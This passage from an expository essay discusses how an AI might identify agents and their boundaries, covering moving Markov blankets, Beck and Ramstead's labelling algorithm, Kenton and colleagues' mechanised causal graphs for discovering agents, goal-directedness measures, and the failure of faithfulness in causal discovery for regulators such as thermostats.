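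The last result was inevitable, because a grid with joined edges looks the same from every cell. A pattern that fills 14 of 16 cells also gives little information about where an object ends. The team called its results inconclusive for structures that matter to agents, and presented the paper mainly as a contribution to discussion.

*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) uses patterns to define action. An entity acts if another possible entity could occupy the same cells in exactly the same surroundings and turn out differently at the next step. This is a "value action" if the two would then differ only in the state of the cells they share, and an "extent action" if they would occupy different cells. Hopping is an extent action, but a model that gives the agent a fixed set of variables can describe only value actions. The definition works for any list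 of patterns counted as entities, and Biehl and Polani leave the choice of list to a separate criterion.

### Labels that change with time

Jeff Beck, also commenting on Demski's post, wrote that most published examples keep the blanket in one place, but that the definition doesn't require this and a moving blanket can describe a thing that exchanges matter with its surroundings. The detection algorithm he published with Ramstead in 2025 detects moving blankets.

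The algorithm works on measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. It labels every element at every moment as interior, boundary or environment. Behind the labels is a much simpler model with three groups of hidden variables, one for each label. If e, b and i summarise the environment, the boundary and the interior, and primes mark the next time step, then apart from constants

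e′ = A₁e + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃e + A₄b + A₅i + noise

i′ = A₆b + A₇i + noise

The first line has no i and the third has no e, so the interior and environment cannot directly influence each other in this model. The algorithm estimates each A, a table of coupling strengths, from the data. Each measurement depends only on the hidden variables that go with its element's current label.

A similar rule lets an element's label change between interior and boundary, or between boundary and environment, but never directly between interior and environment. The grasshopper's middle cell would have to count as boundary for at least one step between containing grasshopper and containing air, so the recording must be fast enough to capture the hop in progress. Elements with the same label can also behave very differently, as burnt and unburnt fuse do in a flame's environment.

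At the start, nobody knows the labels, the hidden variables or the coupling strengths. Checking every possible labelling is hopeless. In their test with a fuse, Beck and Ramstead recorded 200 points at 800 moments, which makes 160,000 labels for each flame. The number of ways to assign them, before one applies the rule about switching, has more than 76,000 digits. They use variational inference instead, the same method of guessing and improving that Pearl's blankets help to speed up. It repeats three steps:

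1. Estimate how likely each label is for each element over time, given the current guess about the hidden variables.
2. Estimate the hidden variables, given those labels.
3. Estimate the coupling strengths and the other parameters, given both.

Each round raises a score, which is a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the data. The score rises with a closer fit but falls with needless complexity, because a more flexible model spreads its probability over more data that never occurred. The procedure can get stuck on a poor answer, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times for each test, with 50 passes through the data per run, and reported the run with the highest score.

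The resulting boundary is made of functions in Wentworth's sense, since each label depends on the measurements as well as the element's position. The fitted model supplies these functions. This answers the grasshopper argument for recorded data, because the same cell can be labeled interior in a history where the grasshopper lands there and environment in a history where it doesn't.

It does much less to restore the causal meaning, because the algorithm learns from recorded behaviour without any interventions. Beck and Ramstead also rule out direct coupling between the interior and the environment from the start, so its absence from the fitted model is no evidence that it is absent from the world. If poison seeps through a membrane and changes the interior directly, the algorithm has to treat the effect as noise or move the labels until the influence seems to pass through the boundary. To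 measure infiltration, an AI would need a second model that allows direct coupling.

### Four tests

Beck and Ramstead simulated a Newton's cradle of five hanging balls, with up to three of them pulled aside at the start. An older method, which looks for a fixed blanket in the forces between the balls, found one object centred on the middle ball, however many were swinging. The new algorithm had two common results. In the more frequent one, the swinging balls are the interior and the balls at rest are the environment. The interior therefore moves to different balls as the swing passes from one side to the other. The boundary consists of balls that briefly move fast because of a collision, so it is empty most of the time.

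In the second answer, the balls at rest are the boundary between the swinging balls on one side, which are the interior, and the swinging balls on the other, which are the environment. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the toy both ways, either as a single pendulum or as two sets of balls acting on each other. That is a reasonable defence of both answers, but an AI would still have to choose between them. If told to leave the object alone, it would have to protect a ball swinging on either side under the first answer, but on only one side under the second.

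The algorithm learned from 200 simulations of a flame moving along a fuse, and in some of them the flame went out. It labelled the flame as the interior, the front and back of the burning zone as the boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse as the environment. When a flame went out, the interior disappeared. This is a success because a flame keeps none of its material as it travels, and critics had cited flames as something Markov blankets could not describe.

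The hidden variables were less intuitive. The flame's interior variable tracked how much heat the flame released but correlated little with its position. The environment variable tracked position better, which makes some sense because the burnt fuse belongs to the environment and its length shows how far the flame has travelled. Some runs instead labelled the burnt fuse as the object and the burning zone as its boundary, but these runs had lower scores.

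In the Lorenz attractor, the only thing to observe is a point moving through three-dimensional space. It circles one centre for a while, then crosses over and circles another. The algorithm labelled the point as the object when it was near the left centre, as the environment when it was near the right centre, and as the boundary while it crossed, so the object and the environment never exist at the same time. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as a single object that changes identity when it passes through the boundary.

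That may describe the point's motion well, but it would be a dangerous way to identify a person. People also alternate between two very different patterns of behaviour, waking and sleeping. If an algorithm labelled a sleeping person as the environment rather than the object, an AI that protected only objects would stop protecting people whenever they fell asleep.

**A simulated cell.** The last test used particles that attract or repel one another depending on distance. They start as a random soup and form a tight nucleus surrounded by a membrane, which later grows rotating arms like flagella. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the early soup, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. Eight particles that circled between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing from one object to another.

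The algorithm separated the parts of the cell, as Beck and Ramstead had hoped. It also gave different labels to two stages of the same membrane and to two stages of the same nucleus, and no label covered the whole cell. A doctor might want to distinguish a nucleus from a membrane, but someone who wanted to protect the cell would need a label that stayed with it as it grew.

The labels were judged mostly by whether they looked sensible to people, which was one of Beck and Ramstead's aims. This is a fair test for a flame, because people agree on where the flame is, but it doesn't help where people disagree, such as on whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

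### Parsimony picks the object

Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that Markov blankets did not determine the choice of these objects. Blankets were already too common to single anything out, and allowing them to move adds vastly more. They write that anyone who wants to apply the free energy principle (FEP) to interesting things must "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" and add another principle. They add parsimony, by which the best labels are those that give the simplest description of the whole system.

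Suppose a grasshopper hops left or right at random around a ring of 100 cells. If we predict each cell separately, knowing only that the grasshopper is there 1% of the time, we need about 8.1 bits per step to describe what happens. If we track the grasshopper instead, we need only one bit per step to record which way it hopped, or none if it always hops towards a light we can see. Parsimony therefore favours a label that moves with the grasshopper, because it shortens the description, and this argument doesn't depend on Markov blankets.

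The blanket still limits which simple descriptions the algorithm may consider, but the algorithm chooses among them by how much they shorten the description of these particular data. Things that always move together, like the cars and passengers in the traffic model, have a shorter description as one object. A thing that behaves in two distinct ways may have a shorter description as two, as happened with the Lorenz point and the cell's membrane. Neither tendency is related to where one agent's interests end and another's begin.

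Beck and Ramstead say that their labels carry no metaphysical significance and that good ones are useful for "prediction, generalization, and data compression". They thereby concede much of what Bruineberg and colleagues had argued, since a boundary chosen for its usefulness to a modeller is closer to a Pearl blanket than to a Friston blanket. The concession also makes their method more defensible, because a scientist who wants a compact theory of flames doesn't need to prove that flames have objectively real edges.

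The present version of the algorithm uses linear equations for the hidden variables, so it treats any nonlinear effect as noise. In the general design, the boundary's hidden variables influence how the labels change, but Beck and Ramstead dropped this link to make the calculation manageable. Without new measurements, the labels soon drift until they carry no information about which element is which. Beck and Ramstead conclude that the algorithm partitions systems sensibly but is unreliable for prediction.

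An AI that plans has to know where people's boundaries would be in possible futures. It could perhaps use a separate world model to generate those futures and then apply the labelling algorithm to each one. The labels would be only as good as the generated futures, and the algorithm might partition the same scene differently in two futures, as it did in two runs on Newton's cradle. The AI would need some way to tell when interiors in different futures were the same person.

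### When stated requirements draw the line

If the data support several boundaries about equally well, something else has to decide between them. Possati, who applied the algorithm to the design of cups, let the designer's requirements do it. He changed the score that the algorithm tries to raise:

new score = old score − Σ (pressure × violation)

The sum runs over the requirements. A violation is how far the boundary's properties fall outside the permitted range, multiplied by a weight. The pressure on a requirement rises as long as the boundary violates it. For example, Possati's espresso cup should have an outer temperature between 40 and 55 °C, with a weight of 1.5. If the nodes in the boundary average 31 °C, they are 9 degrees too cold, so the violation is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. His travel mug should have an outer temperature between 22 and 38 °C, so the same nodes satisfy its temperature requirement.

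Possati tested this on simulated cups, each with 30 nodes from bottom to top. In one experiment he made the readings almost identical at every node, so the data did not favor any boundary. The boundary contained six nodes in all five runs with the requirements for an espresso cup, and three nodes in all five runs with those for a travel mug. Because the data were the same in both cases, the difference came from the requirements alone.

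In another experiment he gradually raised the target for the outer temperature from 25 to 80 °C. The boundary contained two nodes at every target up to about 76 °C. At 80 °C, close to the actual temperature of the simulated cup, it contained eleven.

Possati presents these simulations as an illustration of his theory, not an empirical validation. They greatly simplify the original algorithm. His program assigns nodes by comparing their average readings over time with the average for each group, then adjusts the assignments for the requirements. Nothing in the simulation moves, and this method doesn't check whether the boundary screens off the interior from the environment. The experiments show that requirements can determine which nodes are labelled "boundary", but not that the resulting boundary is a Markov blanket.

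The idea could still help protect people, because it lets them specify what the data cannot settle. Otto might require that his boundary include his notebook, and a woman with a prosthetic leg might require that hers include the leg. But a company whose robots kept bumping into people could just as easily write requirements that favoured smaller boundaries, and the algorithm would satisfy those too. The sudden jump from two nodes to eleven is also worrying, since it means a slight change in a requirement could move several parts of a person into or out of the boundary.

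## What distinguishes an agent from other things with blankets?

A rock wedged in a water pipe isn't an agent, but it has a cleaner blanket than most animals do. Nearly everything that reaches its interior comes through its surface, and the rock stays in one place, so a fixed list of variables can describe it. It also seems to do a job, because it happens to be the right size to stop the water. An AI looking for agents therefore needs a second test to rule it out.

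*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this rock to introduce a definition of an agent. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Roughly, an agent on this definition is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the available information.

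The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons, meaning that they act as they do because they expect a result they want. Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experiment. They change what the system's actions lead to, let the system find out, and see whether it acts differently.

### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1, and the mouse has to choose without knowing which. The causal graph is a chain:

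choice → position → gets cheese

These are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Kenton and colleagues give each of them a mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its parents. They call a graph with both kinds of variable a mechanised causal graph. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting cheese is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

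If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. Changing the mechanisms can reverse this:

| Mouse reaches the square it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
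| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that has had time to learn will switch sides if the experimenter changes the ice or where the cheese usually is. The graph therefore needs an arrow to the mouse's policy from each of the other two mechanisms. It has no arrows in the other direction. Training the mouse to go left every time, for example, doesn't change how slippery the floor is.

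The mouse's policy violates Pearl's assumption of autonomy, because changing the ice or the cheese changes the policy too. On this account, agents are exactly where this standard assumption about causal graphs does not hold. Kenton and colleagues warn that methods that rely on it may fail on data that agents helped produce.

The two arrows differ because the mouse wants the cheese but cares about its own position only because the cheese is in one square or the other. To show this, the experimenter cuts variables off from their effects. When she makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse's position no longer matters, so the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse's policy still responds to where the cheese usually is.

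She also has to check that the mouse responds because of what its choice brings about. She makes the ice so bad that the mouse lands in a random square whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to change its policy, so the response disappears. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it passes both checks. Only the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy does. It marks the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake.

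### What the algorithms need

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for each half of this procedure. The first draws the graph from experiments. It fixes every variable except one, mechanisms included, then changes one of the fixed variables. If the probabilities of the free variable change, it draws an arrow from the changed variable to the free one. It then runs the two checks on every arrow between mechanisms.

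The second algorithm needs no new data. It labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that together the algorithms identify every decision, utility and agent correctly under five assumptions:

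- Each agent's decisions are connected to one another through its own utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents always choose the best policy available, even after the experimenter changes the mechanisms.
- If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
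- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way she likes.

Without the assumption about terminal arrows, the algorithm can label non-decisions as decisions. The assumption rules out these false positives, but only because the theorem assumes that nothing except a decision ever adapts for the sake of its effects.

Requiring agents to choose perfectly is also unrealistic. A gambler might blow on his dice only when the stakes are high. The blowing has no effect on the dice, so cutting it off from its effects changes nothing, and he still responds to the stakes. The arrow from the stakes to his policy therefore fails the second check, and the algorithm doesn't count the blowing as a decision, even though he decided to do it because of a false belief.

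Two of the paper's examples break the assumption about shared utilities and connections. In one, a robot helps a human and has the same utility as she does, but it can learn her preferences only by watching her. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to respect the boundary between a person and her assistant, because the method has more trouble telling them apart when the assistant serves her better.

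In the other example, an agent benefits only from how someone else adapts to it. A teacher who gives stickers to quiet pupils does not benefit from the stickers themselves, but her rule for giving them out makes the class quieter. The algorithm tests her policy while holding the pupils' policies fixed. The stickers then achieve nothing for her, so she has no reason to adapt, and the algorithm fails to identify her as an agent.

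Running the experiments could take a very long time. The mouse graph has six variables, counting mechanisms. Even if each had only two settings, the method would require 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments, each repeated enough times to estimate a probability and let the mouse learn. A graph with 20 object-level variables and their mechanisms would require about 22 trillion experiments. More efficient methods exist for graphs that meet extra conditions.

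### Which system does the adapting?

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent.

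Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) in the same way. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The resulting policy generally isn't an agent, because it is frozen and will not respond if its actions start to have other effects. They consider this a useful insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

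That may be the right way to predict what a trained system will pursue, but using it to draw boundaries places the agent somewhere other than the thermostat. The thermostat's casing is a few centimetres across, while the system that passes the test includes a design team, its tools and perhaps its customers, so no blanket around the thermostat encloses it.

### Who chooses the variables?

Responding to *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), the forum post that announced the paper, the AI researcher Ryan Carey accepted that the definition works once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but he doubted that the physical world comes divided in this way. He suspected that there is no objectively right answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant fights because something inside it represents a wish to save its queen. He thought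 the paper's clear definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that the method depends on the division, but thought repetition supplies it. If the mouse plays the same game many times, the object-level variables describe what happens in a single round. Changing a mechanism means making the same change in every round, so the mouse can learn about it. As for the spinal reflex, he replied that evolution would have given people another one in other surroundings, so the decision behind it was evolution's, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He was interested in what he called "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. He thought humans would qualify and ants probably wouldn't.

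Repeating a game works well with a laboratory mouse, but people rarely play exactly the same game twice, and they can change their whole approach after a single bad experience. An observer who counts each day as a round would see a new policy, while one who counts each year might see the same policy applied to new information.

Matt MacDermott and Everitt, who co-wrote the original paper, later sharpened the objection with other colleagues in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). They point out that one can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent if the slipperiness of the ice is labelled a "mechanism", but finds none if the same quantities appear as ordinary variables, although nothing about the mouse or the ice has changed.

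The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of designing a thermometer. If the model contains the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the utility. If the blueprint is missing, the thermometer becomes the decision. If accuracy is missing instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility. Each answer is a sensible description of what the designer did, but an observer who used only one of these models could mistake the thermometer for the designer's decision or final goal.

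Another commenter asked how much computation the method would take. Kenton guessed that the time would grow with the square of the number of variables, but said he hadn't considered it in detail. The square accounts for comparing every pair of variables, but the published procedure also runs through every combination of settings for the remaining variables, which is where the 22 trillion experiments come from. He suggested merging variables if the method took too much computation. He expected that this would usually preserve whether there is an agent, but not how many there are. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one part that recommends actions and another that takes them. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, and a coarser model contains one.

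Everitt thought the question of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". He saw the work's value as conceptual, because it makes the relations between agency, incentives and influence precise. This defends the paper well as a tool for people who design AI systems, since they already know the main variables and can retrain a system to see what changes. It supports much less well Lakin's hope that an AI could use such methods to find the agents around it.

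### Goals without interventions

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that needs no mechanism variables. It scores how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. The measure assumes whichever level of competence predicts the choices best. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can see the cheese. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

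This measure gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no, and a frozen policy can score highly, but so can the rock. Suppose rocks come in ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. If we treat the rock's size as its choice, the goal of stopping the water predicts that choice perfectly, so the rock gets the maximum score of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions it is applied to, and suggest that intervening, as in the earlier paper, might separate true goals from accidental ones.

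*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares how well a language model performs a task with how well it could perform if it made full use of its capabilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower from them, but it can still score 1 by making full use of the abilities it has. The score helps separate weak motivation from weak ability. It doesn't help find agents, because the evaluator has to know which system is acting before measuring its capabilities.

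### Individuals that are not agents

Biologists have a related problem because colonies, viruses and microbial mats are hard to sort into separate organisms. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. They don't rely on membranes because they want a method that would work on another planet, without knowing what kind of life to expect there. On their account, individuality comes in degrees, and smaller individuals can exist inside larger ones. According to *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, a group meets their criterion if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and adding anything else makes the prediction worse.

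Persistence can show that something lasts but not that it acts, since things that do nothing persist easily. If a coin lying on a table is equally likely to show heads or tails, its present face determines its next face, so it carries its one bit of information forward in full. The toy bacterium has a receptor that switches on and off at random and an internal signal that copies the receptor one step later. Its next state contains two bits, only one of which depends on its present state. In its simplest form, the persistence criterion therefore ranks the coin above the bacterium.

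This measure can also disagree with a physical boundary. *Community First Theory* reports measurements on groups of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. Once a group had eight cells, 27% of them had become effectively self-determined, meaning that knowing about their siblings added almost nothing to predictions about them. Some of the coupling returned before the next division. Every cell had a membrane throughout, but an AI that relied on this measure would count some of them as parts of a group at one stage and as individuals at another.

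Doubrovinski (2026) adds interventions in *Individuality from information and intervention*, which deals with cellular automata (grids like the Game of Life). A region is autonomous if any change made inside it can be recovered from some connected region at a later time, while changes to the ring of cells around it leave almost no trace in that later region. Doubrovinski calls this the interventional counterpart of a Markov blanket. He proposed the main ideas, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the definitions and proofs.

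He applied it to a rule under which a cell switches on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on. Changes to the surrounding ring had no effect on a square of 16 cells after 8, 16, 24 or 32 steps, but up to 12 bits of information reached it at other times. Every other square of that size gives the same results, whatever it contains, so this world has no preferred individuals.

Adding a membrane turned out to be difficult. If the membrane consists of cells in a particular state, random changes to the region almost always break it open. If it is built into the rules of the grid, anyone can find it from the graph alone, so the test adds no information. Doubrovinski concludes that autonomy needs a membrane that can break and then repairs itself, and he leaves constructing one as an open problem. This is close to Critch's definition, which requires a living system to make decisions that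 keep its boundary in place.

### Six things and two tests

The table below applies both tests to six things, setting aside the problems with snapshots. Kenton and colleagues discuss the rock, the thermostat, the firm and the trained policy. The verdicts on the flame and the bacterium come from applying their definition.

| | Does it have a clear blanket? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
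|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes, its surface | No |
| Flame | Yes, if the blanket can move | No, it spreads to nearby fuel whatever follows |
| Thermostat | Yes, its sensor, switch and casing | Not alone, but yes together with its designers |
| Bacterium | Yes, its membrane and receptors | Not if its swimming rule is fixed, but its lineage may evolve a new rule |
| Company | Doubtful, since its staff, records and suppliers are spread out and deal with many outsiders | Yes, for example by changing its prices |
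| Trained game-playing program | Yes, the positions it receives and the moves it sends | Not once it is frozen, but yes together with its training |

Only the company clearly passes the adaptation test on its own, and its blanket is the least clear. A modeller could draw the blanket around its accounts, its offices or its employees, and each choice would leave out something the company uses to make decisions.

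Whether the program counts as an agent depends on how it receives the rules. Suppose it reads them as part of its input and plays differently when they change. One observer might say that it has adapted its policy, and another that it has one fixed policy, which takes the rules into account. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this ambiguity is general, because whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one has decided to count as adaptation. The same could be said of a person, whose brain might follow one fixed learning rule all her life.

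### Can the tests work together?

The adaptation test does not outline a region. The mouse graph has variables for the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese, but none for its skin, whiskers or brain. By Pearl's rule, the choice's blanket is only the mouse's position. An agent in such a graph is a group of decisions and utilities, and a utility can be far outside the body. If a woman works to protect a forest, the state of the forest is one of her utilities, but the trees are outside her boundary.

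The blanket test has the opposite weakness, so each test can sometimes correct the other. The algorithm identifies a human and a robot with the same utility as one agent, but a blanket could separate their bodies. The adaptation test can help show whether the influence crossing a boundary is directed, while infiltration measures only how much gets in. Kenton and colleagues describe a content recommendation system that is rewarded for predicted clicks. If its model of the user comes from past data, a change in how people's opinions react to the content will change the predictions, and training will produce a different policy. This suggests that the system's influence on opinions is directed and not just a side effect.

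One difficulty is that the tests for blankets and for adaptation need different graphs. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues consider a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a payout. The payout mechanism affects what the program receives in one round, and the program uses that information to revise its policy for the next. When they leave the earlier round out of the graph, this path becomes a single arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy. An AI that looked for a blanket in the shortened graph would find the environment directly affecting the program's interior, although the information had arrived as an input. To avoid this, it would have to look for blankets in the graph of the full history and use the shortened graph only to test for adaptation.

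Abel and colleagues would expect a combined test to remain relative to the observer's choices. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice made by the observer, and they cite both Markov blankets and the work of Kenton and colleagues as ways of making such choices. They go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, because a choice of variables can be better or worse for a given purpose, and they suggest comparing frames by how well they predict or explain. But adding a second test doesn't remove the need to choose, and an AI that combined the tests would have two sets of choices to justify.

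The most promising way to combine blankets with adaptation is to use the blanket to determine where the adaptation happens. A sleeping woman won't respond if someone tells her that a switch now does the opposite of what it did yesterday, so an observer has to wait until she wakes to count her as an agent. But if the observer waits long enough, the thermostat also counts as an agent, because its designers may eventually replace it with a better one. The difference is that the woman learns about the switch through her senses and revises her own policy, while the thermostat changes only when somebody reaches in and alters it, which would count as infiltration under Critch's measure. One could therefore make Everitt's idea of a proper agent more precise by requiring a system to adapt using only what arrives through its passive boundary.

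This test would also be fairly safe to run on people, unlike a search for leaks in someone's boundary. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can inform a human about changed consequences by telling her. For the game-playing program, the answer would depend on the region. If the boundary encloses only the program, it fails the test, because retraining writes new values directly into its interior. If the boundary also encloses the training code, the larger system passes, because the rewards arrive as inputs. Both regions have blankets, so someone still has to specify which region the question is about.

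## Can causal structure be recovered from observations?

Suppose an AI already has the right variables for a cell and the water around it, and can observe them but not intervene. With enough observations, it could learn how often each combination of values occurs. Those frequencies may be enough to find the cell's boundary, but not to tell which way influence crosses it.

### Three graphs with the same probabilities

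The toy bacterium's graph was N → R → S, with each copy correct nine times in ten. With both arrows reversed, the signal is a coin toss, the receptor copies the signal, and the nutrient copies the receptor, as if the cell were releasing nutrient into the water. In a third version, the receptor is the coin toss, and the nutrient and the signal each copy it. Each combination of values has the same probability in all three versions.

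Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent. Averin and colleagues explain that equivalent graphs connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that are not connected to each other. None of the bacterium's three graphs has a collider, and in each of them N and S are independent given R.

R is therefore the blanket of S in all three, but it does a different job in each. Observing R = 1 always raises the probability of both nutrient and signal to 90%. Forcing the receptor on separates the three cases:

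| Graph | Role of the receptor | Nutrient present after do(R = 1) | Signal on after do(R = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N → R → S | Carries influence inward | 50% | 90% |
| S → R → N | Carries influence outward | 90% | 50% |
| N ← R → S | Influences both sides | 90% | 90% |

An AI limited to observation could not determine whether R belonged to the passive or the active boundary. Critch's measures of infiltration and exfiltration depend on that distinction.

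Colliders are the exception, because chains and common causes don't produce explaining away. In the alarm network, we can therefore tell from observations alone that the arrows from movement and power surges both point into the alarm.

Time order settles many of the other cases, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses it to direct every arrow between variables at different moments. When readings are too far apart, a cause can take effect before the next reading, so the two appear simultaneous. To direct arrows between variables that appear simultaneous, the method has to make assumptions about the form of the equations and the noise. It also allows the causal graph to change from one period to another, as a person's might between waking and sleep. It assigns each moment to the kind of period whose Markov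 blankets best predict the data, but the user has to specify how many kinds there are.

Infrequent readings can also hide an influence completely. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) gives the example of a randomly varying voltage across a capacitor. The voltage determines the current, which is proportional to how fast the voltage is changing. If the readings are further apart than the time over which the voltage stays correlated with its own past values, the voltage and current look like independent noise, and no statistical measure will connect them.

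### When a regulator hides an influence

A learner needs an assumption called faithfulness to infer a causal graph from independencies. Under this assumption, every independence in the data reflects a missing connection, so if two variables are independent, neither influences the other. The assumption fails when influences cancel out, and a regulator's function is to cancel influences.

Take a house with a heater that responds to the weather. Let O be how far the outdoor temperature is from its average, with variance 1. The heating H and the room temperature T are

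H = −O + e

T = O + H + n

where e and n are noises independent of O and of each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives T = O − O + e + n = e + n. The outdoor temperature acts on the room directly, yet the two are uncorrelated. A learner that drops the connection on this evidence misses the environment's influence because the regulator is working.

The damage doesn't stop at one missing arrow. The standard PC algorithm starts with every pair of variables connected. It removes a connection as soon as it finds that the pair are independent, either outright or given some set of other variables. Here it removes the one between O and T and keeps the other two. It then notices that O and T become dependent once it knows H, which is the mark of a collider, so it draws

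O → H ← T

According to this graph, the weather and the room both affect the heating, and the heating has no effect on the room. An AI that believed this graph would expect that switching off the heating in January would not make the room colder. More data would not correct the error, because the probabilities fit the false graph perfectly. Kennaway found the same problem with the control systems he studied, whose data were always faithful to some causal graph but never to the real one.

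The room's blanket is easier to recover than the arrows, because it consists of O and H in both the true graph and the false one. If e and n each have variance 0.1, the correlation between O and T at a fixed level of heating is about 0.69, so an AI that measured the heating could see that the weather still mattered. But this evidence also weakens as the heater becomes more precise. If the variance of e is reduced to 0.001, the correlation is only about 0.10.

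Kennaway simulated a controller that, like a real thermostat, senses only the quantity it is meant to hold steady and not the outside disturbances. It corrects that quantity about a hundred times faster than the disturbances change it. The controller's output and the controlled quantity act on each other directly, but their correlation was 0.002. The output and the disturbance are connected only through the controlled quantity, but their correlation was −0.999. A learner that relied on these correlations would connect the output to the disturbance instead of to the controlled quantity.

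*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that among all the distributions a graph allows, the unfaithful ones are "nowhere dense", which roughly means that they never fill a region, however small. If influences had randomly chosen strengths, an AI would almost never see them cancel exactly.

One reply is that the parameters of natural systems aren't set at random. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellation is very likely in systems shaped by evolution or engineers, and cite biochemical pathways that compensate for one another. This seems decisive here, because an AI looking for living things is looking for systems that keep their interiors steady.

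The other reply is that near-cancellation does almost as much harm. If the heater cancels 90% of the outdoor deviation, the correlation between O and T is about 0.22, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires around 160 independent readings. If the heater cancels 99%, the correlation is about 0.02, and the same chance requires nearly 16,000. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) found in simulations of linear systems that such near-violations of faithfulness become much more common as a graph contains more loops, where a loop counts whichever way its arrows point.

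Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on graphs of only five variables in *Since Faithfulness Fails*. They generated 90 datasets with small neural networks, fitted networks of the same kind to the data, and scored every possible graph. This ruled out an unsuitable model or a poor search as the cause of any errors. With 8,000 observations, almost 25% of the connections were wrong on average, and the method recovered 35 of the 90 graphs as fully as observations allow. With 2,500 observations, it recovered 34.

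### Interventions on something that pushes back

Interventions can also miss causal effects. If an experimenter warms the air outside the house, the heater compensates and the room stays at the same temperature, so the weather seems to have no effect. Mazaheri and colleagues give a genetic example in which gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, and the two effects cancel, so suppressing A alone leaves C unchanged.

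They propose intervening on several variables at once. If the heating is held fixed, a change in the weather moves the room temperature by the full amount. Their method needs only a weaker form of faithfulness, which requires a variable to visibly affect any variable it reaches by a single route. The number of experiments grows with the square of the number of variables, far fewer than the exhaustive procedure for discovering agents needs, but each experiment may have to hold many variables fixed together. They tested the method on synthetic data and note that real datasets with large-scale interventions of this kind don't yet exist.

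On a person, such an experiment would mean stopping her from shivering, putting on a coat or going indoors, and then chilling her.

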